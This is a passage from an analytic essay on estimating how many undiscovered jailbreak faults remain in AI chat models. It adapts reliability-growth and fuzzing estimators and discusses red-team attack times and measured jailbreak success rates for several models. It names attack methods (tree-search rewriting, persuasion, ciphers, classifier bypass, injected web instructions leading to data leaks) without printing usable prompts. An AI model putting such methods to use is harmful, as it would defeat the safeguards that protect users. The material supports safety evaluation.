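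Two red teams that both type prompts into a chat window are much like the two activity logs. A red team and a different kind of source, such as reports from early users or a replay of past conversations, would be more independent. The fourth condition would still be a problem, because ordinary users are unlikely to reveal a fault that needs an unusual attack, and two red teams may both have missed it for the same reason. Capture–recapture is therefore better at showing that many faults remain than at showing that few do.

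### When testers learn during the campaign

The detection rate μ is supposed to stay the same throughout testing. But testers learn which approaches a model resists, build on partial successes and share tools. If μ changes with time, the detected fraction becomes

F = 1 − exp(−M), where M is the total of μ over all the hours of testing.

Suppose μ rises steadily from 0.002 to 0.012 per hour over 100 hours. M is 0.7, so testing finds half the faults, just as it would at a constant 0.007. If the chat model has 12 faults, testers will find about 2.4 in the first 50 hours and 3.6 in the next 50. With a constant μ, discoveries would slow down as faults ran out. Here the testers' learning speeds them up, so a model that assumes a constant μ gives an infinite maximum-likelihood estimate of the total and makes the system look worse than it is.

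The case where testers run out of ideas is more dangerous. Suppose their methods can reach only five of the 12 faults, and find each at a rate of 0.03 per hour. After 100 hours, a colleague shows them a new method that finds each of the other seven at the same rate.

| Hours | New faults expected |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 2.3 |
| 20–40 | 1.2 |
| 40–60 | 0.7 |
| 60–80 | 0.4 |
| 80–100 | 0.2 |
| 100–120, with the new method | 3.3 |

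At 100 hours, more than seven faults remain, but the record looks like that of a model with five faults, almost all of them found. The quiet period shows that the testers have exhausted their current ideas, but the failure times alone cannot show whether they have found all the faults.

### What fuzzing research found about adaptive search

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating a fuzzing campaign like a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is an individual insect, and each distinct program behaviour is a species. Ecologists' formulas can then estimate how many behaviours remain unseen, how likely the next input is to reveal one, and how many more inputs are needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. These estimates use the rare behaviours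 already seen as evidence about those still unseen.

The formulas assume that each behaviour keeps the same chance of appearing. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they save inputs that reach new parts of a program and build later inputs from them. Böhme called the resulting error adaptive bias. He ran one such fuzzer, AFL, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on.

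Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the remaining risk in an adaptive campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable, the campaign may have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall to that level.

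The estimates are too low because they draw on the whole record, including the early inputs, while the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. For example, a fuzzer might have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug with each input. If it reaches a nearby piece of code after a million clean inputs, that chance might rise to 100 in a million, but the rule of three would still give an upper limit of three in a million. Similarly, when red-teamers have just found a promising approach, their long record of failed attempts is a poor guide to their chance of success in the next hour.

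These estimates can also overstate the remaining risk. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) examines the Good–Turing estimate, which counts pieces of code that ran only once. Some pieces can run only if others do, so a single unusual input can add many to the count and make the estimate too high. The equivalent in red-teaming would be to log one jailbreak as ten new faults because it worked on ten topics.

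Adaptive bias may also fade as a fuzzer runs out of useful feedback. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan to test this. Other researchers have suggested that the bias is negligible from the point where the number of behaviours seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, so the study will look at that point. Attanayake and colleagues will compare adaptive fuzzers with random ones on real programs, and will also use artificial programs for which they know the right answer. They caution that the bias might level off or even grow again.

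It seems less likely to fade in red-teaming, because people can invent new methods or read about them, whereas a fuzzer has a fixed set of ways to change an input.

### What a 40-fold rise in attack time measures

The best-known evidence that AI safeguards are getting harder to defeat measures testers' effort. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says its experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known vulnerability for the first system, but more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

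A 40-fold rise in effort does not mean that the newer system has one-fortieth as many faults, because each fault may instead be harder to find. If a system has N faults and testers find each at rate μ, the first discovery takes 1/(Nμ) hours on average. With 40 faults and a rate of 0.15 per hour, that is 10 minutes. The average would rise to nearly seven hours if only one fault remained, or if all 40 remained and the rate for each fell to 0.00375 per hour.

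| Newer system | Average time to the first discovery | Faults left after the developer fixes that one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fault, as easy to find as before | 6.7 hours | 0 |
| 40 faults, each 40 times harder to find | 6.7 hours | 39 |

The UK AI Security Institute's other findings suggest that faults became harder to exploit. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and it reports that joint biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers had also added layers of defence, such as separate systems that monitor conversations. An attack that must get past several layers takes longer to build, even if many such attacks exist. But developers must also have removed some easy faults, since a publicly known attack was enough to jailbreak the first system but not the second.

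Continuing the tests after the first success would help distinguish the two cases. Testers would take about seven more hours on average to make a second discovery if 39 hard faults were left, and would never make one if none were left.

Two attack times are also very little data. If search times were random in the way a growth model assumes, an observed ratio of 42 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The two tasks also differed somewhat, because applying a known attack involves less searching than inventing one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

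Davies adds that the institute's attackers become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress. If its experts were more skilled by the second test, the 40-fold rise understates how much harder the second system was to attack, because a team with only the earlier skills would have needed even longer.

The rise also applies to only one heavily defended subject. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. An analyst who used the seven-hour figure to set a detection rate for the whole model would be badly wrong about most of its faults.

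General progress in AI does not seem to remove these faults by itself. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards. A detection rate measured on one company's model is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another company's model, even if the two models are equally capable.

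### What testers can do about it

Bringing in a fresh team or testing at random provides new evidence, while letting the detection rate vary or setting a prior on future attackers mainly makes the analyst's assumptions explicit. A company that cannot afford to do all of these should probably start with a fresh team or random testing.

**The analyst can hold back a fresh team of testers until the end of the campaign.** These testers see none of the earlier results. If they test a copy of the model without the latest fixes, the analyst can see how many of the known faults they rediscover. Suppose the first team found four faults and the fresh team finds five. If four of the five are already known, the first team detected about 80% of the faults. If only one is known, it detected about 20%. With the gamma prior, the estimated number of faults the first team missed is about 1.5 in the first case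 and 11 in the second.

Five faults are too few for a precise answer, since one rediscovery out of five is compatible with a true fraction anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. But finding four new faults in a short time would be a clear sign that the earlier quiet period was misleading. The UK institute's work on Claude Fable 5 was a test of this kind, though for a narrower kind of failure. The institute's experts needed only a few hours to get past safeguards that had survived a long bounty.

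The fresh team should differ from the first in its training and tools. Otherwise, the two will find the same behaviours simply because they search in similar ways. The fresh team should also succeed far more often against unsafe models than against safe ones, which is the discriminating power that Kaur wants developers to measure. Even a fresh team cannot test with methods that nobody has invented yet.

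Testers can run random tests alongside the adaptive search. They fix a list of situations in advance, draw from it at random and ignore earlier results when choosing the next test. If 300 such tests find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate across the list, with 95% confidence. An adaptive search cannot provide such a limit, however many attempts the testers make.

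The random tests also show whether the adaptive testers are still learning. Attanayake and colleagues define adaptive bias as the difference between the discovery rates of the two methods at each stage. If random tests keep finding one new fault per 1,000 attempts while the adaptive search rises from two to six, the testers are still improving, and it is too early to treat a later lull as a sign that few faults remain. However, random tests find few faults for the effort they take. They also cover only the situations on the list, so they are more useful for estimating harm in ordinary use than for predicting attacks.

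The analyst can let the detection rate depend on effort, giving later hours more weight if testers have become more productive, or less if they are running out of ideas. In the running example, discoveries came after 15, 35, 60 and 90 hours, and the experts expected 12 faults.

| Assumption about the second 50 hours | Faults remaining | New faults expected in the next 100 hours at the latest rate |
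|---|---|---|
| Half as productive | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Equally productive | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Twice as productive | 7.9 | 3.4 |

The estimated number of remaining behaviours hardly changes, because with so few discoveries it depends mostly on the experts' prior. The forecast for the next 100 hours nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Four discoveries are too few to show which row is right, so the weights have to come from records of what the testers were doing. The log should therefore record when testers adopt a new method or tool, and the analyst should treat later hours as a new kind of testing with its own detection rate.

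Automated campaigns produce enough data to estimate the change directly. Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme used a regression model that allows for adaptive bias to predict the rate at which a fuzzer will reach new code later in a campaign. Its predictions were more accurate than those of existing methods. A similar approach could suit automated red-teaming, where a program may make thousands of attempts an hour.

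The company can set a prior on how much faster future attackers will be, since they will have methods and tools that the testers lacked. It can ask experts a question whose answer can be checked later: "If an attack takes our best team seven hours today, how long will it take a good team a year from now?" If the answer is one hour, 1,000 hours of testing today without a successful attack are equivalent to only 143 hours of attack next year. The 95% upper limit on the rate of successful attacks then rises from one every 333 hours to one every 48.

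The experts will be unsure, so the analyst should average over several answers. Suppose six faults remain and today's testers would find half of them in another 100 hours. If attackers are equally likely to be one, three or ten times as effective as these testers, they will find 4.7 of the six on average in the same time, compared with three for the testers.

Multiplying the detection rate works only for faults that today's methods can find. In the earlier example, seven of the 12 faults had a detection rate of zero until a new method appeared, so multiplying the rate would have had no effect. The experts have to include such faults in λ, and the analyst has to treat them as undetected however long the test was. If three of the 12 expected faults are beyond current methods and testing finds half of the other nine, the Poisson estimate of the number remaining is 7.5 instead of six.

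## When the model changes between tests

A growth model subtracts the faults that testers have found from the total, which works only if each fix removes one fault and adds none. Developers usually respond to red-team findings by retraining the AI model or changing its filters, so the system they release differs from the one the red team attacked.

### Why growth models assume perfect fixes

*A testing-coverage software reliability model considering fault removal efficiency and error generation* explains that most early growth models, including Jelinski and Moranda's and Goel and Okumoto's, assume that every fault is fixed immediately and perfectly. The total number of faults in these models therefore stays constant during testing.

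Even fixes to ordinary code often go wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues found that 15–25% of the fixes they studied in four operating systems were incorrect. At those rates, there would be a 48–68% chance that at least one of the chat model's four fixes was wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe cases in which fixing one bug introduced a second, whose fix could introduce a third.

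Retraining a model has wider and less predictable effects than repairing code. Suppose the developer trains the chat model to refuse harmful requests written in a cipher, which it used to answer. The model may refuse requests in that cipher but still comply with those in a slightly different one, in which case the underlying fault remains. It may instead become more cautious with all disguised text, which would remove several faults at once, including some that nobody had found. The training may also make the model behave worse elsewhere, for example by making it easier to persuade. Or the model may just get better at recognising tests.

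Changing a safety classifier raises the same problems, even though it does not change the model. After the Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique but does not remove the weakness behind it, which remains for anyone who gets past the classifier. Anthropic says the change also made the system flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

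### An Italian study of three models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful intents, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the promising ones and rewrites them based on the target's replies. In a persuasion attack, the attacking model rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. Each intent went through both attacks, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and an attempt counted only if at least four of them rated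 the response harmful.

| Confirmed success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got an answer | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got an answer | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model did worst. Fable 5 did best regardless of how many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two depended on that number. When one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

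Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It responded to 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When it did answer in a tree search, it failed almost as often as Opus 4.8. Refusing does protect users, but it can hide faults that reappear when a later version answers more. If Fable 5 had answered the same share of tree-search prompts as Fable 5.1, and had failed on the extra ones at the same rate as on those it did answer, attackers would have succeeded about 7.1% of the time instead of 5.0%. That would account for over half of the rise to 8.75% in Fable 5.1. It would not explain the persuasion results, where the gap remains large among answered prompts.

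A more serious problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that Franco used a newer attacking model for the second campaign, which took place some months after the first. A success rate depends on both the attacker's skill and the target's weaknesses, so either change could have contributed to the rise from 2.7% to 8.2%. Nobody has measured how often the newer attacker would succeed against Fable 5. If it succeeded 2.7% of the time, the whole rise would be due to the change of target, whereas a rate of 8.2% would mean it was all due to the change of attacker.

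Franco thinks the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. One of his arguments is that a stronger attacker should raise all the success rates by about the same factor, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and tree search only 1.7 times. This is some evidence, but a better writer could help persuasion much more than tree search, because a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it, while a tree search can discard bad attempts.

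He also points out that a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But the model that scored prompts during the search had also changed. The judges confirmed 60% of the successes the first scorer flagged against Fable 5 and 94% of those the second flagged against Fable 5.1, so the second scorer may have been stricter and missed more real successes. Confirmed child-safety failures rose from 1 to 34 under persuasion, but hardly changed with both attacks combined, going from 77 to 75.

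A partial rerun would resolve much of this uncertainty. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 for 1,000 independent attempts, about 6% of the full campaign, would be enough to estimate the missing rate to within about two percentage points. Developers who expect to replace their attack tools should therefore keep the old model available and run part of each new campaign on it.

### Why replaying old jailbreaks shows a different trend

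0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems and markets a scanner for testing them, reports steady improvement over a similar period. It tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. These are a vendor's figures, published without the size of the catalogue.

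Replaying old attacks measures how well a developer has dealt with known faults, but it is a poor measure of unknown ones, because developers can study published jailbreaks and train against them. Suppose an old model has 12 faults, four of them known, and retraining removes those four but adds three others. In a replay, the number of working attacks would drop from four to none, even though the new model still has 11 faults.

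Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, tested with the same attacker, show a similar difference. Standard disguises such as ciphers and encodings succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. But tree search, which invents new wording, worked almost equally well on both once they answered. Analysts fitting a growth model can replay old jailbreaks to check whether past fixes still hold, but should not treat a drop in the number that still work as a drop in undiscovered faults.

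### Allowing for imperfect fixes

The simplest way to relax the assumption is to give each fix a probability p of removing its fault and let it add q new faults on average. After n fixes, the expected failure rate is

μ[N − n(p − q)].

With p = 1 and q = 0, this is Jelinski and Moranda's model. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) uses a version with an extra factor for requirements that change between rounds of development.

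In the running example, testers have found four of the chat model's faults, and about six remain undiscovered. The developer tries to fix the four, which leaves 6 + 4(1 − p + q) faults, including known ones that the fixes failed to remove. The last column gives the average number of fixes needed to clear all 12 faults, 12/(p − q).

| Quality of each fix | p | q | Faults remaining after four fixes | Fixes needed to clear 12 faults |
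|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 15 |
| Poor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 40 |
| Adds as many faults as it removes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.0 | No progress on average |

Retraining may also remove undiscovered faults. In that case, the analyst should replace p with the average number of faults that each fix removes, which can be greater than one. Both p and q are hard to estimate. Retesting the four known faults gives some information about p, but estimating q requires a fresh search of the whole model, since the new faults could be anywhere.

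*RESID* (Chakraborty, 2011) models partial repairs instead. Each section of a program starts with a probability p of being buggy, and every repair multiplies that probability by a known factor α. A section with a 50% chance of being buggy still has a 15% chance after one repair if α is 0.3, and 45% if α is 0.9. This could represent training that narrows a weakness without removing it. But the model leaves out the main danger of retraining, because its repairs never make anything worse and never affect other sections.

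*Multi release software reliability modelling incorporating fault generation in detection process* describes a more elaborate model that covers successive releases and allows the fault-correction process to change partway through. Each extra feature has to be estimated, and four failures provide little data for doing so.

### Treating a new version as the old one plus changes

An analyst can also apply Quigley and Walls's model for evolving designs, which separates inherited faults from those that the changes introduce. The model treats failures with no identifiable cause as a constant background rate, so they do not add to the fault count.

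Suppose the developer retrains the chat model, and experts think each of the six undiscovered faults has an 80% chance of surviving. They also expect the retraining to introduce three new faults. The new version then starts with an average of 7.8 faults, 4.8 inherited and three new.

These two groups should have different detected fractions. The inherited faults have already survived 100 hours of testing, so they are probably harder to find. If another 100 hours would find 30% of them and 50% of the new ones, the expected number remaining is

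4.8 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.9.

With Poisson priors, the chance that no faults remain is exp(−4.9), or less than 1%. Assuming testing finds half the faults in each group would have given 3.9 remaining faults, which is too low. The testers should also retest the four faults the developer fixed earlier, since checking them directly takes less work and is more reliable than estimating how many have returned.

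This seems the best of the available reliability models for a modest update, because it relies on experts' judgements about specific changes, which they know something about. It is less useful when a developer trains a new AI model from scratch, because nobody can say which faults the new model has inherited.

### When the new system is supposed to be better

Developers often argue that an update is safe because the old version was safe and the new one is an improvement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much confidence this argument justifies. They used conservative Bayesian inference, so their results are worst cases.

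Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The assessor also believes, with a doubt of α, that the old system fails on at most a share p of demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure probability is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p),

provided that c is greater than α. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the result is 11%. This is so high because, in the worst case, the new system always fails if either belief is wrong.

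Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value of c for bug fixes, since programmers' fixes improve software more often than they make it worse. The table applies their formulas to 50% and two higher values, with the same beliefs about the old system.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst-case failure probability before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
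|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2.8% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Confidence in the improvement matters a lot before testing but makes little difference after 1,000 clean tests. No amount of testing brings the figure below 0.1%, because the new system might be exactly as good as the old one, and the old one might fail exactly once in 1,000 demands. To get below that limit, the assessor needs some confidence that the old system was much better than required, or even perfect. Such confidence might be plausible for a reactor's protection system but not for a general-purpose chat model.

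Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for a new system is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000.

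This is because clean tests quickly rule out very high failure rates. If the old system might have had such a rate, the new one might have a moderate rate instead, which would be an improvement but would take more testing to rule out.

For an AI model, c should come from the developer's record with earlier updates. Franco's two comparisons show one apparent improvement and one apparent decline. A simple rule for estimating a probability from a short record is to add one success and one failure, which gives a 50% chance that the next update is an improvement. Two comparisons are weak evidence, especially since the attacker changed in the second, but 90% would be hard to justify.

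### Giving old data less weight

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao say one could reasonably object that this is too strict. Small changes can greatly reduce reliability, but they rarely do, so the old evidence is "still relevant, but a little less so". They add that it is hard to say how much less.

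One way to express the loss of relevance is to multiply the old data by a weight w between 0 and 1. For example, if testers saw no severe failures in 1,000 hours with the old version or in 100 hours with the new one, the total weighted exposure is 1,000w + 100 hours. The table is based on a flat prior and the assumption that tests are independent.

| Weight on the old data | Effective clean hours | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that the next 100 hours are clean |
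|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | One per 33 hours | 50% |
| 0.1 | 200 | One per 67 hours | 67% |
| 0.5 | 600 | One per 200 hours | 86% |
| 1 | 1,100 | One per 367 hours | 92% |

The choice of weight changes the limit by a factor of 11, so an analyst should report the result for several weights. The experts can help choose the weight, w, by saying how many hours of testing the old version they would exchange for one hour of testing the new one. If they say ten, w is 0.1.

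New results can show that a weight is too high. The chance of three or more failures in the new version's first 100 hours is 0.5% if the old data have a weight of 0.5, but 30% if the weight is 0.05. Three failures in that time would therefore be a good reason to discard most of the old data.

Discounting makes the old data less informative but does not allow for the new version being worse. With a weight of one half, four failures in 1,000 hours count as two failures in 500 hours, which widens the range of plausible rates but leaves the estimated rate unchanged. If retraining had tripled the failure rate, roughly the difference Franco measured between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, any weight above zero would pull the estimate towards the old, lower rate.

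The weight can also differ between kinds of failure. In Franco's study, persuasion succeeded on 0.5% of requests about crime and fraud with Fable 5 and 15.7% with Fable 5.1, while the rate for privacy rose only from zero to 1.0%. But a developer has to choose these weights before seeing the new results, and could not have told from the version number which category to worry about.

Data from several earlier models would help more than a long record from one. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, call products similar if an assessor has no reason to expect one to be more reliable than another. Similar products can still have different failure rates, and the assessor needs to see many products to learn how much those rates differ. In the paper's examples, confidence in a new product rose only modestly, even when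 all the earlier products had performed extremely well.

### Hidden risk states

Another approach is a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between states that nobody can observe directly. Pievatolo, Ruggeri and Soyer (2012) use one in *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for imperfect debugging* because programmers do not notice when they introduce a bug and can only infer it from later failures.

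Suppose the chat model is either sound, with one failure per 100 hours of testing, or degraded, with one per ten hours. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is degraded. Each update has a 10% chance of degrading a sound model and a 30% chance of repairing a degraded one. After the next update, the chance that the model is degraded is therefore

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13%.

The developer then tests it for 20 hours. The probability falls to 2% if there are no failures, but rises to 20% after one failure and 71% after two. Unlike discounting, this method accounts for the possibility that an update makes the model worse, and it shows when a short retest is enough to remove that doubt.

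Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a much larger model of this kind for AI systems in use. It has one fast-changing state for the system's interactions and three slow-changing states for risks from the system's data, hardware and AI model. An analyst would continually update all four states from the system's behaviour. Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees under stated assumptions but acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify which component is responsible for a risk. The same failures could come from bad training data or from a flaw in the AI model.

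Even the two-state version needs probabilities for what an update does, and a developer with only a few comparable updates can hardly estimate them. If the developer has no basis for those probabilities or for a discount, it is better to start the estimate again. For the chat model, this means returning to the experts' prior of 12 faults and no longer counting the earlier test hours. The developer can still use the known faults as tests and the records of past updates to inform the new prior.

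### Changes after release

A system can also change while people are using it, even if its weights stay the same. A new tool can turn a minor fault into a serious one. A chat model that obeys instructions hidden in web pages might only give an odd answer, but with access to email it could send someone's private messages to a stranger. Some faults may cause no failures until the tool is added, so their detected fraction is zero however long the earlier testing lasted. If experts expect two such faults, the chat model's estimate rises from six faults to eight.

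New users can have a similar effect. Littlewood and Wright therefore treat each combination of product and environment as a separate case, even if the product has not changed. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the unit than the old one. An AI company could make the same mistake by offering children or hospitals a model with a good record among programmers.

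Safeguards can become looser as well as tighter. Fable 5 originally blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, introduced in August, passes on about 85% fewer biology requests, so Fable 5 now answers most of the questions it used to pass on. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. But the clean record from before August is weak evidence of how Fable 5 handles the newly permitted questions, because the earlier safeguards rarely let it answer them.

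Tightening a filter is usually safer, but it does not always reduce the number of failures. Since June, cybersecurity requests blocked by Fable 5's filters have gone to Opus 4.8 instead. In Franco's study, which did not include these filters, the two attacks succeeded on 9.2% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.3% with Fable 5. A tighter filter would send more requests to Opus 4.8 and could therefore increase the number of harmful answers, although these should usually do less damage because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

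### A rule for carrying evidence over

A developer should carry test results over at full weight only if it can show that the change could not have made the failure in question more likely. Salako and colleagues' clearest example is an added safety monitor that can only stop the system, so every failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one. For an AI model, the equivalent is a filter that ends the conversation instead of passing the request to another model. Even here, they would leave a little doubt, because adding a safety feature has occasionally made a system less safe.

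Most changes to AI models do not meet this condition.

| Change | What the developer can carry over |
|---|---|
| Extra filter that only blocks | The old upper limit on the failure rate |
| Looser or replaced filter | Results for requests that both filters treat in the same way |
| New tool or group of users | Results for situations that were already common, if the tool cannot affect them |
| Narrow retraining | Discounted results, once testers have replayed the known faults and searched for new ones |
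| Broad retraining or a new model | The list of known faults and the lessons for the experts' prior |

Before using discounted results, testers should attack both versions with the same people and tools to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the attack. The analyst should then calculate the estimate twice, once with the old data at the highest reasonable weight and once with it at zero. If only the first calculation supports release, the developer needs to test the new version further.

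## Checking the estimate and deciding how to use it

An estimate of remaining faults depends on the experts' prior, the detected fraction and often a discount on old data, all of which involve judgement. The developer needs some evidence that such estimates are accurate before using one to decide on a release.

### How well growth models have predicted

Littlewood and Sofer describe the predictions of Jelinski and Moranda's model as "often grossly inaccurate", and found that their own Bayesian version was only sometimes better.

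The most encouraging results come from Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted Goel and Okumoto's curve to test data from four software releases and compared its predictions with the defects found in the first year of use. He rescaled the counts to protect confidential data.

| Release | Remaining defects predicted at the end of testing | Found in the first year | Total predicted after 53–71% of test hours | Total found in testing and the first year |
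|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 | 98 | 134 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 203 | 128 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 | 163 | 81 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 84 | 51 |

Three of the four final predictions were very close, but the earlier ones were much too high or much too low. Wood also had to adjust the method. For Release 4, he added test hours from other groups that were reporting defects. Releases 2 and 3 overlapped, so he combined them in a two-stage model, which predicted 33 remaining defects, and 28 were found. He says the need for these changes was evident during testing, but he also says he examined Release 2 because its prediction had been much too high, which sounds more like hindsight. He concludes that no single method seems to suit every release, so the results do not show how well an unadjusted method would do on a fifth release.

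Release 2 also had very few customers, so the other 56 predicted defects may have existed without anyone running into them. Too little use can also make a forecast for an AI model impossible to score, as with Claude Fable 5, which was withdrawn after three days.

The predicted total depended heavily on the choice of model and the measure of exposure. At the end of testing for Release 1, other growth models predicted totals from 102 to 462. The highest came from a version of Littlewood's model, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Those harder faults might take more than a year to appear. For Release 4, measuring exposure in calendar weeks gave no usable prediction until week 15, when the predicted total was 457. It fell to 85 over the next four weeks. Measuring exposure in hours of computer time gave totals of 48 to 52 over the same period.

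In a larger and more recent study, *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) fitted nine growth models to 88 projects with about 384,000 defects. On average, the models explained 90–98% of the variation in the cumulative number of defects, but no model was best for every type of project. A good fit is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because a cumulative count can only rise and many smooth curves will follow it closely. Mičko and colleagues cite a study of five projects in which the best-fitting model made the worst predictions.

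In *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) used four growth models to generate artificial records of defect discovery, selected those that resembled the project of interest, and trained a neural network on them. Across 60 real data sets, the network's predictions were up to 23.3% more accurate than those of traditional growth models. The method could appeal to AI developers, who have few past records to learn from, but the artificial records carry over the growth models' assumptions. Kim and colleagues also note that public data sets rarely show how many defects were still undetected when the record ended. Tests on such data can therefore check predictions of the next discoveries, but not of the number of defects remaining.

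Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about how the faults found in testing relate to those that customers experience. Managers usually care more about finding many faults cheaply than about imitating customers, and the same is true of red-teaming.

### Predicting the second half of a campaign

As the simplest check, a developer can fit the model to the first half of its own test log and predict the second half. In the running example, testers found faults after 15, 35, 60 and 90 hours, and the experts expected 12. An analyst with only the first 50 hours of data would have estimated a detection rate of 0.0036 per hour and forecast 1.7 new faults in the next 50 hours, when testers found two.

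The forecast was good, but it would have been hard to prove wrong because it gave a 97% chance to anything from zero to four new faults. Experts who expected six faults instead of 12 would have forecast 1.3 new faults, so the result hardly helps to choose between the priors.

This check is more useful for an automated campaign with dozens of discoveries. Tandem's Release 1 would have failed it, because after 58% of the test hours the model predicted a total of 98 defects, but testers had found 100 by the end of testing. The final prediction was still almost exactly right, so an early failure may only mean that the model needs more data. Wood suggests waiting until the predicted total changes by no more than 10% from week to week, which usually takes about 60% of the test period. But a stable prediction can still be wrong, as it was for Release 2, where the predicted total stayed between 182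 and 184 for the last six weeks.

A campaign can also pass the check while missing most of the faults, as in the earlier example of testers whose methods could find only five of the 12.

### Scoring a series of forecasts

Splitting a campaign in half tests only one forecast. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) proposed ways to compare a series of forecasts with what happened. They aimed to help users choose a model for each application instead of looking for one that is always best. The details below come from Abdel-Ghaly's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models* (1986).

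After each failure, the model forecasts the time until the next one. Let u be the forecast probability that the next failure would occur by the time it actually did. If the model forecast a 20% chance of a failure within ten hours, and the failure came after exactly ten hours, u is 0.2. When the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A u-plot shows how far they depart from an even spread.

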